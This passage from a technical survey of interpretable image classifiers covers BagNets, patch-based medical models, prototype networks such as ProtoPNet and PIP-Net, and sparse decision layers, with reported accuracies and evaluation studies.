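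For each patch *i*, the network computes a list of 2,048 features, *F*ᵢ. An ordinary ResNet averages such lists over the image and multiplies the result by a list of weights *w* for each class. Both steps are linear, so their order makes no difference:

*w* · (average of *F*ᵢ) = average of (*w* · *F*ᵢ)

The right-hand side gives each patch its own score for the class. These scores, arranged by position, form a heatmap whose average is the logit, apart from any fixed offset. The heatmap therefore shows exactly how each patch contributes to the logit.

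The same algebra works for an ordinary ResNet-50, but each *F*ᵢ in that network can depend on the entire photograph, whereas a BagNet gives a patch the same score whatever surrounds it.

### What the restriction costs

BagNet-17 reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which matches AlexNet, an early deep network that used the whole image. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. The PyTorch software library lists 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50 trained with a simple recipe.

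The gap is wider when only the first guess counts. The Tübingen research group berenslab later retrained the networks and published the results in *BagNets v2*. The table compares these results with PyTorch's figures for ResNet-50.

| Network | Receptive field | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9, retrained | 9 pixels | 46.1% | 70.4% |
| BagNet-17, retrained | 17 pixels | 58.3% | 80.8% |
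| BagNet-33, retrained | 33 pixels | 65.5% | 86.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 76.1% | 92.9% |

The group retrained the BagNets because the original BagNet-33 had layers with weights close to zero, which amplified rounding errors. Modern graphics processors often use less precise arithmetic, which lowered the model's top-1 accuracy from 66.7% to as low as 58.0%.

BagNets are also slower, at about 155 images a second against 570 for ResNet-50. Smaller strides leave more positions to compute.

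The exact size of the patch scores matters little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every score above a certain threshold with 1 and every other score with 0, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points at the best thresholds. Counting the patches that score above the threshold for each class therefore works almost as well as averaging the scores.

### Fingers and fish

Brendel and Bethge searched ImageNet's validation photographs for the patches that scored highest for each class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background. Anglers pose for photographs holding up the tench, so fingers are good evidence for this class even though they are not part of the fish. If an ordinary heatmap had highlighted the middle of such a photograph, people would probably have concluded that the classifier had correctly detected the fish.

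The network also relied on unexpected features for other classes. It recognised book jackets mainly by their lettering, so it confused them with printed T-shirts and websites. It recognised grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, which is not unique to grooms.

The patches also explained individual mistakes. BagNet-33 labelled a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and its top patches showed the rounded green edges of cucumber pieces. VGG-16, an older network that isn't restricted to small patches, misclassified the photograph too.

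### Why five wheels beat a bicycle

Suppose someone changes several parts of an image *x*, by amounts *δ*₁, *δ*₂ and so on, with more than one patch width between them. No patch then contains more than one of the changes, so their effects on a logit *ℓ* add up exactly:

*ℓ*(*x*) − *ℓ*(*x* + *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + …) = [*ℓ*(*x*) − *ℓ*(*x* + *δ*₁)] + [*ℓ*(*x*) − *ℓ*(*x* + *δ*₂)] + …

If painting out the front wheel lowers the logit for "bicycle" by 2 and painting out the saddle lowers it by 1, painting out both lowers it by 3. A user can test parts one at a time and add the effects to work out the effect of any combination.

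The drawback is that the parts don't have to belong together. Suppose each wheel contributes 2 to the logit, and the frame and saddle together contribute 3. A complete bicycle then gets 7, while five loose wheels on an empty background get 10. Brendel and Bethge also use the bicycle example, explaining that a BagNet counts wheels the same with or without a frame.

### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

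Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary networks also rely largely on collections of small features. They first compared the BagNets' logits with VGG-16's. The correlation was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. Any two fairly accurate classifiers will agree to some extent, so this is weak evidence.

The researchers then scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which keeps the statistics of a network's local features but not the arrangement of objects. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled pictures are very hard for people to recognise. The test favours VGG-16 because the algorithm preserves the kind of feature that VGG networks compute. The algorithm does not work for ResNets.

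The additivity equation provides a more general test. Brendel and Bethge masked regularly spaced squares covering about a quarter of each image, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart barely interacted, but they interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

BagNet heatmaps also identify parts of an image that matter to other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about an eighth of the image, and measured ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class. It fell to 0.263 when the squares came from BagNet-17's heatmaps, but only to between 0.379 and 0.545 when they came from any of four post-hoc methods with full access to ResNet-50. The two networks must use many of the same parts of the image, though they may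 process them differently.

Later experiments suggest that the resemblance holds for older networks at moderate distances. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into tiles and shuffled them. With tiles about 75 pixels wide, a plainly trained ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy. With tiles about 37 pixels wide, it kept 28%, while a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% and people kept 76%. The plainly trained network kept 80% when fine texture was smoothed away. It seems to depend mostly on local shapes, some of them larger than a BagNet's patches, and much less on how those shapes are arranged across the picture.

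Some recent networks do use the overall arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 tiles form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets a pair right only if it names both animals correctly. SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with captions, got 77.8% of the pairs right. A transformer trained on class labels got 23.6%, although its ImageNet accuracy was about the same. BagNets scored near chance, which is below 2%.

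### What locality rules out

A BagNet fails the anagrams because both pictures contain nearly the same patches and therefore get nearly the same logits. Only the patches that cross a seam between tiles differ, and the near-chance score shows that they did not help. For the same reason, a BagNet cannot detect differences that lie only in how parts are arranged, and it can detect the outline of an object much larger than a patch only through the outline's local pieces.

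A BagNet can count only in the limited sense that more wheels add more evidence. It can't determine whether an image contains exactly two wheels. If each wheel raises the score for "yes" by the same amount, and two wheels are enough for a "yes", three wheels will raise the score further. One large wheel may also fill as many patches as two small ones.

Some tasks that seem to need more than small patches can be solved largely without it. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to say whether a picture contained a closed outline among distracting open lines. Psychologists believe that people solve such tasks at least partly by following the line around. BagNet-33 got close to 90% right. Its heatmaps showed that it relied on loose ends on short segments. Every distracting line had long segments,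 so a loose end on a short one meant that the main outline was open.

An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 99.95% on the same task. When Funke and colleagues added distractors with short segments, BagNet-33 failed and ResNet-50 still did well, which suggests that ResNet-50 wasn't using the same trick. A BagNet is a useful baseline because it can show that a task is solvable from local clues, though not how another network solves it. The blogger evjang also recommends BagNets as baselines.

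### How readable is a patch?

A reader can see where a BagNet's evidence is in the image, but still has to recognise what is there. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) builds on an earlier finding that people's recognition of a cropped image drops sharply below a certain size, rather than fading gradually. That size varies from image to image, while a BagNet's patch is always the same width, so some patches will show a clear beak and others a brown smear.

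Ambiguous patches can help explain the network's errors. In one photograph, it mistook a thimble for a gas mask, and the top patches do look like parts of a gas mask when viewed alone. They explain the error better than the full picture does. But a deep network with 2,048 unnamed features still computes the score for each patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Brendel and Bethge say explicitly that by interpretability they mean only how the model combines evidence from patches. If a patch contains both lettering and a sleeve, the heatmap does not show which one contributed to the score.

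Nearly 600 scores per class are also a lot to inspect. Many are small, and the positive and negative scores partly cancel out. Locality therefore works best where the evidence is small, familiar to the reader and confined to a few places. Photographs of everyday objects rarely meet all three conditions.

### Sparse BagNets for eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, comes much closer. Its early signs are tiny bleeds and bulges in blood vessels, which ophthalmologists know well. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, adapted BagNet-33 to photographs of the retina. They had it compute the patch scores directly, in a single pass, and added the scores to the training loss:

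loss = classification error + *λ* Σ |*A*ᵢ|

*A*ᵢ is the score of patch *i*, and the sum runs over all patches and classes. The penalty drives scores to zero unless they help enough with the classification. The heatmap is therefore sparse, and most of the retina shows no evidence either way.

The task was to detect disease serious enough for a referral. ResNet-50 classified 94.2% of the test images correctly, the ordinary BagNet 93.6% and the sparse BagNet 92.8%. On 15 images that an ophthalmologist had annotated, 79% of the patches with positive scores in the sparse BagNet contained a lesion she had marked, compared with 22% in the ordinary BagNet. Djoumessi and colleagues showed her the apparent false alarms again, and she judged that almost all of them probably contained lesions she had missed.

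When the networks graded the disease on a five-step scale, sparsity lowered overall accuracy only from 86.4% to 85.0%. But the sparse network did not recognise a single severe case as severe, and graded 95% of them as moderate. This barely affected overall accuracy because severe cases were only 3% of the images. The ordinary BagNet graded 52% of the severe cases correctly with the same small patches, so the small receptive field can't be the whole cause. Severe disease involves larger lesions, and evidence spread over many patches incurs a higher sparsity penalty.

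A later version detects any retinopathy, including the mild stage that specialists often miss. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, report 90.6% accuracy for it, against 91.4% for ResNet-50. Each network was more accurate on five of ten image collections from other sources. The largest gap was on photographs from Paraguay, many of poor quality, where the sparse BagNet scored 77.3% and ResNet-50 87.7%.

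They then tested whether the patches help doctors. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, judged sets of 60 images under three conditions. The sets were deliberately hard, and the network classified 75% of the images correctly.

| What the ophthalmologists had | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild cases | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image alone | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| The image and the network's answer and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
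| The same, with up to 12 patches marked | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the network's answer. The marked patches added three points overall and twelve on mild cases, but both differences could be due to chance. The evidence for a gain in speed is much stronger. Doctors were about a quarter faster with the patches than in either of the other conditions. The network's wrong answers did not measurably lower their accuracy, but with only 15 such images per condition, a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

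### Larger patches for chest X-rays

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle more directly. It cuts each chest X-ray into 64 separate squares, each 64 pixels wide, runs an ordinary classifier on every square and averages the logits. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.907 across ten findings, and the same classifier applied to whole images scored 0.908. The exception was pneumonia, on which the system did worse, though larger squares helped.

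Radiologists had outlined the abnormalities in the test images. The highest point of the system's map fell inside the outline in 48.5% of cases, against 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the whole-image classifier and 81.4% for a radiologist. Wienholt and colleagues warn against reading too much into such scores. Suppose a network detects fractures only from a letter "R" that appears on every X-ray with a fracture. A map that correctly showed what the network used would highlight the letter and score zero, while a map that highlighted bones at random would sometimes land on the fracture.

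Something similar happened when the system wrongly labelled one X-ray as a collapsed lung. The map traced a chest tube, a treatment for the condition. A patch-based map can expose a shortcut like this because it lies in a particular part of the image. A difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines would affect every square alike, so the map would look uniform. Wienholt and colleagues also point to diagnoses that combine distant signs, such as congestion of the lungs, which often involves an enlarged heart as well as changes in both lungs. Averaging separate squares can't represent that combination.

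### Letting patches interact again

Several recent designs give up some locality to recover such combinations. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) adds a self-attention layer between BagNet-33's features and the patch scores. Self-attention is the mechanism transformers use to exchange information between positions. For age-related macular degeneration, which can involve larger lesions, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 76.8%, and to 77.3% with the sparsity penalty, compared with 78.2% for a plain ResNet-50. For diabetic retinopathy, where small patches already suffice, accuracy hardly changed.

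The regions highlighted by the sparse version contained annotated lesions more often than those highlighted by the plain BagNet. But the score at one spot can depend on patches elsewhere, so painting out a distant lesion may change it, and the additivity equation no longer holds.

Some designs keep BagNet's final sum but not its small patches. *Soft-CAM* (2025) computes a map of class scores in ordinary convolutional networks and averages it, without limiting their receptive fields. *SAP-ViT* (2026) splits each logit of a vision transformer into one term per patch after self-attention has repeatedly mixed the patches, and it can map the evidence back to the image only approximately. Both designs' maps can look just like a BagNet's and add up just as exactly, but a highlighted square's score could change if everything outside it were covered. *This actually looks like that* (2024), by contrast,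 keeps the 33-pixel limit and compares each patch with stored examples, which readers can also compare it with.

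## Prototype networks: comparing image parts with stored examples

A BagNet's heatmap shows which patches counted towards a class, but readers have to work out what the network recognised in them. Prototype networks also show a stored example that each patch resembles. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network). ProtoPNet classifies birds by comparing their parts with stored examples, much as a birdwatcher might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one. Rudin, who had argued for networks that reason about parts, helped design ProtoPNet.

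### From a grid of features to a score

The backbone is an ordinary convolutional network. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a list of up to 512 features. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species in CUB. A prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can measure the distance *d* between it and the features at any position. It converts this distance into a similarity:

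*s* = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*))

Here *ε* is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is close to 0 for large distances and rises steeply as the distance approaches 0. For each prototype, the network computes 49 similarities, one per position, and keeps only the highest.

Chen and colleagues give two of these scores for a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. The similarity is 3.954 to a stored head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 to a stored head of a Brewer's sparrow. If *ε* is negligible, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31.

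The last layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With these weights, the two heads contribute the following amounts to the logits:

clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 ≈ 3.23

Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 ≈ −0.53

The other 1,998 prototypes contribute in the same way. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on ruling species out. Without the negative weights, the two contributions would be 3.95 and 1.45.

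Before that stage, training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The loss adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The first is low when every training photograph has at least one position close to a prototype of its own species. The second is low when all of every photograph's positions are far from the prototypes of other species.

The network then replaces each prototype with the nearest list of features from any training photograph of the same species. A ProtoPNet prototype is therefore identical to the features at one position in a real photograph, so that photograph can illustrate it. Li and colleagues' digit classifier instead needed a decoder to draw its prototypes, and Chen and colleagues report that this decoder fails to produce realistic pictures of natural scenes.

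Replacing the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the top class's logit is far enough above the others. With ten prototypes per class, this guarantee requires a large gap of at least 13.9 between the top two logits.

On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy was between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the backbone. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version of the same network, and with two older backbones it was more accurate. Summing the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes.

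### What the box leaves out

ProtoPNet is faithful by construction if *r* is the list of 2,000 similarities, because the logits depend only on those similarities. But users see pictures with boxes drawn on them, and the network does not use the boxes. To draw a box, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, smoothing between the values. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of values in the enlarged map. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one box surrounds the head, with a similarity of 6.499, and another surrounds the wing, with a similarity of 4.392.

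Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2024) that these boxes are misleading. In most of the backbones researchers had used for such networks, the features at every position can depend on the entire photograph. Even the smallest average receptive field they found, in VGG-19, covered about 70% of it. The features for the box around the woodpecker's head may therefore also describe its wing or the tree behind it. Similarly, the stored prototype is shown as a crop, but its features come from a whole training photograph.

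*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, calls prototypes part-based if they represent a region and case-based if they represent a whole patient example. ProtoPNet's prototypes count as part-based, but their features may describe the whole image, which blurs the distinction.

Carmichael and colleagues also object that enlarging the map assumes each grid position corresponds to the same relative position in the photograph. A network that swapped the rows and columns of its grid would get the same scores but draw its boxes in the wrong places. Ordinary convolutional networks don't do this, so the size of the receptive field is the more serious problem.

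Their own network, PixPNet, takes its features from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller. When it displays a match, it marks the whole receptive field. The table gives its accuracy on uncropped bird photographs for three backbones, each with features from an earlier and a later layer. "Area" is the average share of the photograph that a position can depend on.

| Backbone | Area, earlier layer | Accuracy | Area, later layer | Accuracy |
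|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |

Within each backbone, the smaller receptive field lowers accuracy by about three points. PixPNet's best result, 81.8%, comes from a different backbone whose receptive field covers the entire photograph, so it does not show that a network can localise parts without losing accuracy. A receptive field covering 9.7% of the photograph is still a square about 70 pixels wide, compared with 33 pixels for the largest BagNet.

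To test the maps, Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random pixels and restored the real ones in each map's order of importance. With VGG-16 and the earlier layer, they had to restore 7% of the pixels to recover the original similarity using PixPNet's map, and 36% using the enlarged map.

They also found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used no separate validation set, and that ProtoPNet's accuracy on the test photographs had influenced its training. The reported accuracies of these networks may therefore be somewhat too high.

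A large receptive field shows that distant pixels can affect a match, but not how much they do. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure this directly. They take the prototype with the strongest match and search for small changes outside its box that weaken the match as much as possible. Then they record how far the box moves and how much the similarity falls. If the network compared only what was inside the box, neither would change. In one of their examples, the similarity drops by 75%.

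The search looks for the most harmful changes, so it measures the background's worst-case influence rather than its usual influence. Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy that works with existing backbones. During training, they run each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside a prototype's matched region hidden, and penalise differences between the two similarity maps. This discourages dependence on the surroundings, while PixPNet's smaller receptive field prevents it beyond a known distance.

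### Noise and compression

Even a correctly placed box explains a decision only if the network's similarity scores match people's judgments of which patches look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether ProtoPNet's matches make sense to people and whether images that look the same to people get similar scores.

In their first experiment, they added noise that people can't see, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They calculated the noise so that a prototype would match a different part of the bird. In one example, a stored head matched the head in the original photograph. After they added the noise, the stored head matched the stomach with a higher similarity, and the network still named the right species.

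They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They moved at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93% with ResNet-34. Training the networks on images with similar noise reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

Such noise has to be calculated for a particular network, so it is unlikely to appear by accident. JPEG compression is much more common. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed every photograph of those species, and trained ProtoPNets on these together with the photographs of the other 100 species.

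| Backbone | Accuracy, same species compressed in the test | Accuracy, no test photographs compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

If accuracy on the 100 untouched species stayed near 80%, ResNet-18 must have identified only about 10% of the other birds once the compression was gone. The network had learned to use traces of compression as evidence of the species. This is another case of encoding, because the explanation still showed one bird's head beside another, with nothing to suggest that the compression mattered.

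Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, largely solved the problem. ResNet-18 then reached 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the uncompressed one, though the similarities it computed still changed somewhat with compression. But the designer has to know about the irrelevant cue in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where people are worse at noticing that a match makes no sense.

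### Whether people can use the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation on 950 online participants, 50 per study. The researchers hid the species names so that the participants, who were not bird experts, had to rely on the explanations. For ProtoPNet, they left out most of the technical details and showed mainly the pairs of matching patches.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, but participants still believed 53.6% of the wrong predictions, compared with 73.2% of the correct ones.

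In the other task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was right. The table gives the results for birds that the network had classified correctly. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. ProtoTree is a later network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks for one of them at each branch.

| Explanation | Participants who chose the right species |
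|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% |
| BagNet | 45.6% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% |

Grad-CAM, the only post-hoc method of the four, did best. This ranking is only rough, because the displays differed greatly and participants had to work through the last two branches of ProtoTree themselves. But it does show that an explanation can come directly from the model's calculation and still be hard to use.

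Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, where a negative correlation would indicate agreement, it was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither ProtoPNet result was statistically significant, but the reported p-values correspond to only about ten data points each, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement. The evidence that people and the network judge similarity differently is therefore stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

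Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

### PIP-Net

Prototype networks can treat image parts as similar when people don't, and *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to how the networks learn. In its example, children in cartoons are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad if there is neither. A network trained only to separate the two classes can use one prototype for both the sun and the dog, because both mean "happy". It would classify the cartoons correctly, even though people don't see the sun and the dog as similar.

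PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. The backbone produces a grid of about 26 by 26 positions. At each position, the network assigns a share to every prototype, and the shares add up to 1. It receives two altered versions of the same photograph, with changes that people would consider unimportant. Corresponding patches should then get the same prototype. If *z*′ and *z*″ are the two lists of shares for a patch, the loss is

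*L* = −log(*z*′ · *z*″)

Suppose both versions give 0.9 to the same prototype and 0.1 to another. The product is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the loss is about 0.2. If the two values are swapped in one version, the product is 0.18 and the loss is about 1.7. The loss reaches 0 only when both versions assign the whole patch to the same prototype.

The network could also reach 0 by assigning every patch in every photograph to one prototype. Another term prevents this by penalising prototypes that do not appear in a batch of training images.

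PIP-Net then learns the classes, still using both terms. Each prototype's presence score is its highest share anywhere in the image. To score a class, PIP-Net multiplies each presence score by the class's weight for that prototype and adds the results. No weight can be negative, so finding a prototype never lowers a class's score. More than 99% of the weights become zero during training. The result is a scoring sheet that people can check by hand.

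Other researchers had already reduced the number of prototypes. ProtoPShare merges similar ones after training, and ProtoPool learns a small set that several classes share. Nauta and colleagues compared these models on CUB and measured purity, which is how often a prototype's ten best-matching patches contain the same labelled part, such as an eye or a wing.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in total | Prototypes per prediction | Purity |
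|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 400 | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

Among the older models, those with fewer prototypes tend to have less pure prototypes, as the cartoon example would suggest, but PIP-Net avoids this. About four of the ten prototypes in a typical prediction support the predicted species, and the other six support alternatives. These counts exclude prototypes with a presence score of 0.1 or less, so the short list does not always show the complete calculation.

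Much of the gain in purity comes from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. With a ResNet backbone, PIP-Net's purity is 0.65, still higher than ProtoPNet's 0.46. Both stages of training also matter. After the first stage alone, purity is 0.60 with ConvNeXt and 0.29 with ResNet.

Purity is also an indirect measure of whether people would find image patches similar. In the first stage, the network learns to treat an altered patch as the same patch, but it is never trained on people's judgements about whether two different birds' wings look alike. Two wings can count as the same part even if a birdwatcher would find them quite different. But some prototypes that people would understand easily, such as one that responds to anything bright blue, get low purity scores.

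PIP-Net can also abstain, because all the scores stay near zero if an image contains none of the prototypes that matter for any class. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network trained on cat and dog breeds, setting its thresholds so that it accepted 95% of the cat and dog photographs. It then wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

The design also works outside closely related classes, but it loses more accuracy there. On 158 varied ImageNet classes, PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy with 262 prototypes, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. Because PIP-Net keeps only the highest share for each prototype, it also can't count parts, so a photograph with one wheel can get the same presence score for "wheel" as a photograph with four.

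PIP-Net also drops ProtoPNet's comparison of new patches with stored ones. Its prototypes are outputs of the backbone, and the training patches that activate them most serve only as illustrations. Readers have to infer from these examples what each prototype responds to, as they would with any other unit in a network, although high purity makes this easier.

### Prototype models of 2025 and 2026

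Recent models have made more progress on similarity and the number of prototypes than on location. LucidPPN (2025) addresses similarity by separating colour from shape. With ProtoPNet, a user who sees two matching wings can't tell whether the network matched their colour, their outline or both. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that LucidPPN depends on another pretrained model to find the parts. LucidPPN's accuracy on birds is 81.5%, below the 84.2% of an ordinary ConvNeXt, but on car models it is 91.6%, above ConvNeXt's 87.8%.

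In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the number of prototypes and the problem of duplicates, which they argue ordinary training causes. Late in training, the features of all photographs in a class converge towards their average, and the prototypes for that class move towards the same point. A user may then see ten boxes around the same head. Earlier models added penalties for similar prototypes, but the objective of classifying correctly can outweigh them.

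Their model, AMP, makes such duplicates impossible by requiring the prototypes of each class to be perpendicular to each other. For a list of features *f*, the evidence for a class is

*E* = *σ*₁(*u*₁ · *f*)² + *σ*₂(*u*₂ · *f*)² + …

Each *u* is a prototype of norm 1, and each *σ* is a learned importance that can't be negative. Every training step subtracts a small amount from each *σ* and sets it to zero if the result would be negative. Prototypes that contribute too little therefore disappear, and each class ends up with its own number of prototypes.

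Perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same part of a bird, because the features at one position can point partly along several directions. Jia and colleagues therefore add loss terms that concentrate each prototype's response in a small area and penalise overlap between the responses of different prototypes. They report better accuracy and faithfulness than earlier readable models. However, these terms don't ensure that a prototype's response depends only on the pixels in the area where it appears.

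OPAL, a model by Carretero and colleagues, takes a simpler approach to the number of prototypes by giving every class exactly five. Their directions are fixed beforehand, so training adjusts only the backbone and one small layer. At each position, OPAL assigns all the prototypes shares that add up to 1, which discourages several of them from responding to the same place. It then takes each prototype's highest share across positions and rescales the resulting list of scores to norm 1. It predicts the class whose five scores have the largest sum.

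OPAL needs no extra loss terms. Across nine backbones and five image collections, it matched or beat the ordinary network's accuracy in 39 of 45 comparisons. With a ConvNeXt backbone, it classified 85.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network, and it also did better on cars, pets, dogs and flowers. Using one prototype per class instead of five lowered its average accuracy to about one percentage point below the ordinary network's. Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of prototypes may not suit every class, and that classes can't share a prototype even when they share a feature.

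Location remains a problem in OPAL. Carretero and colleagues describe the displayed patch as the exact evidence behind each score, but they find it by rescaling grid coordinates to the size of the photograph, as ProtoPNet did. In the ConvNeXt they used, each position has a receptive field several times wider than the photograph. *Beyond L₂* (2026) describes prototype networks in general as using the same steps as ProtoPNet, none of which limits what a patch's features depend on. OPAL's scoring does not require such a large receptive field, so designers could combine it with a restricted backbone like PixPNet's and measure how much accuracy they lose.

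## Sparse decision layers and sparse features

OPAL gives each class five prototypes of its own, so its classifier for 200 bird species has 1,000 of them. The sparse low-dimensional decision model (SLDD-Model), from *Take 5*, also uses about five features per class, but all 200 species share a pool of 50. A person can study 50 features one by one, but has to work out what each one responds to, because the features come without names or stored examples.

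### Fifty features, five for each class

The usual starting point is ResNet-50, whose last layer connects each class to all 2,048 features. For 200 species, that makes 409,600 weights. The SLDD-Model, which is converted from this network in four steps, keeps about 1,000 of these weights.

First, the whole network trains with an extra loss term that makes features respond to different parts of the image. The term turns each feature's map into shares that add up to 1 over all positions. It then scales the shares by how active the feature is and how much weight the predicted class gives it. If *s*ₗ(*i*) is the scaled share of feature *l* at position *i*, the term is

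*L* = −Σᵢ maxₗ *s*ₗ(*i*)

Only the feature with the largest value at each position counts toward the term. Suppose two features each have a scaled total of 0.5, all of it at one position. If both respond to the beak, the term is −0.5. If one responds to the beak and the other to the wing, it is −1, which is better because training minimizes the term.

Second, a fitting program called glm-saga chooses the 50 features. It keeps the backbone fixed and fits new weights for the last layer, starting with a penalty so heavy that all the weights are zero. As the penalty weakens, one feature gets non-zero weights before the others. The program adds that feature to the pool and starts again, until the pool has 50 features.

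Third, glm-saga fits weights for the 50 chosen features by minimising

classification error + *λ*[*α* Σ|*w*| + ½(1 − *α*)‖*W*‖]

The sum of absolute values drives many weights to exactly zero, and ‖*W*‖, the norm of all the weights, keeps the others small. Lowering *λ* in stages produces a series of classifiers with more and more non-zero weights. The designer picks one with an average of at most five non-zero weights per class.

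Fourth, the backbone trains again with these weights fixed, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them. The table shows accuracy before and after this step.

| Images | ResNet-50, all features | 50 features, before step four | 50 features, after step four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 86.6% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| NABirds | 84.4% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 91.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
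| Stanford Cars | 93.6% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 44.8% | 72.8% |

*Take 5* reports that the model keeps 97% to 100% of the baseline's accuracy in the first four rows. The 100% is for aircraft, where the baseline is a ResNet-50 that was trained without the extra loss term and reached 90.0%. Compared with the network in the table, the model keeps about 99% on aircraft. On ImageNet it keeps 96%, but would keep only 59% without the fourth step.

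Using a small pool of features reduces accuracy more than limiting each class to five features. When the five could come from all 2,048 features, accuracy was 86.5% on CUB and 76.7% on ImageNet, within a point of the original network's. But those models used hundreds of features, many of which responded to a single class. A feature that responds only to clay-coloured sparrows doesn't help explain why the model classified a bird as one. With 50 features for 200 species, each feature is used for 20 species on average, which pushes it towards something they have in common. One trained model had a feature that corresponded to needle-shaped bills, and another had one that corresponded to aircraft with four engines. Other features matched none of the attributes that people had labelled.

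### Simpler weights

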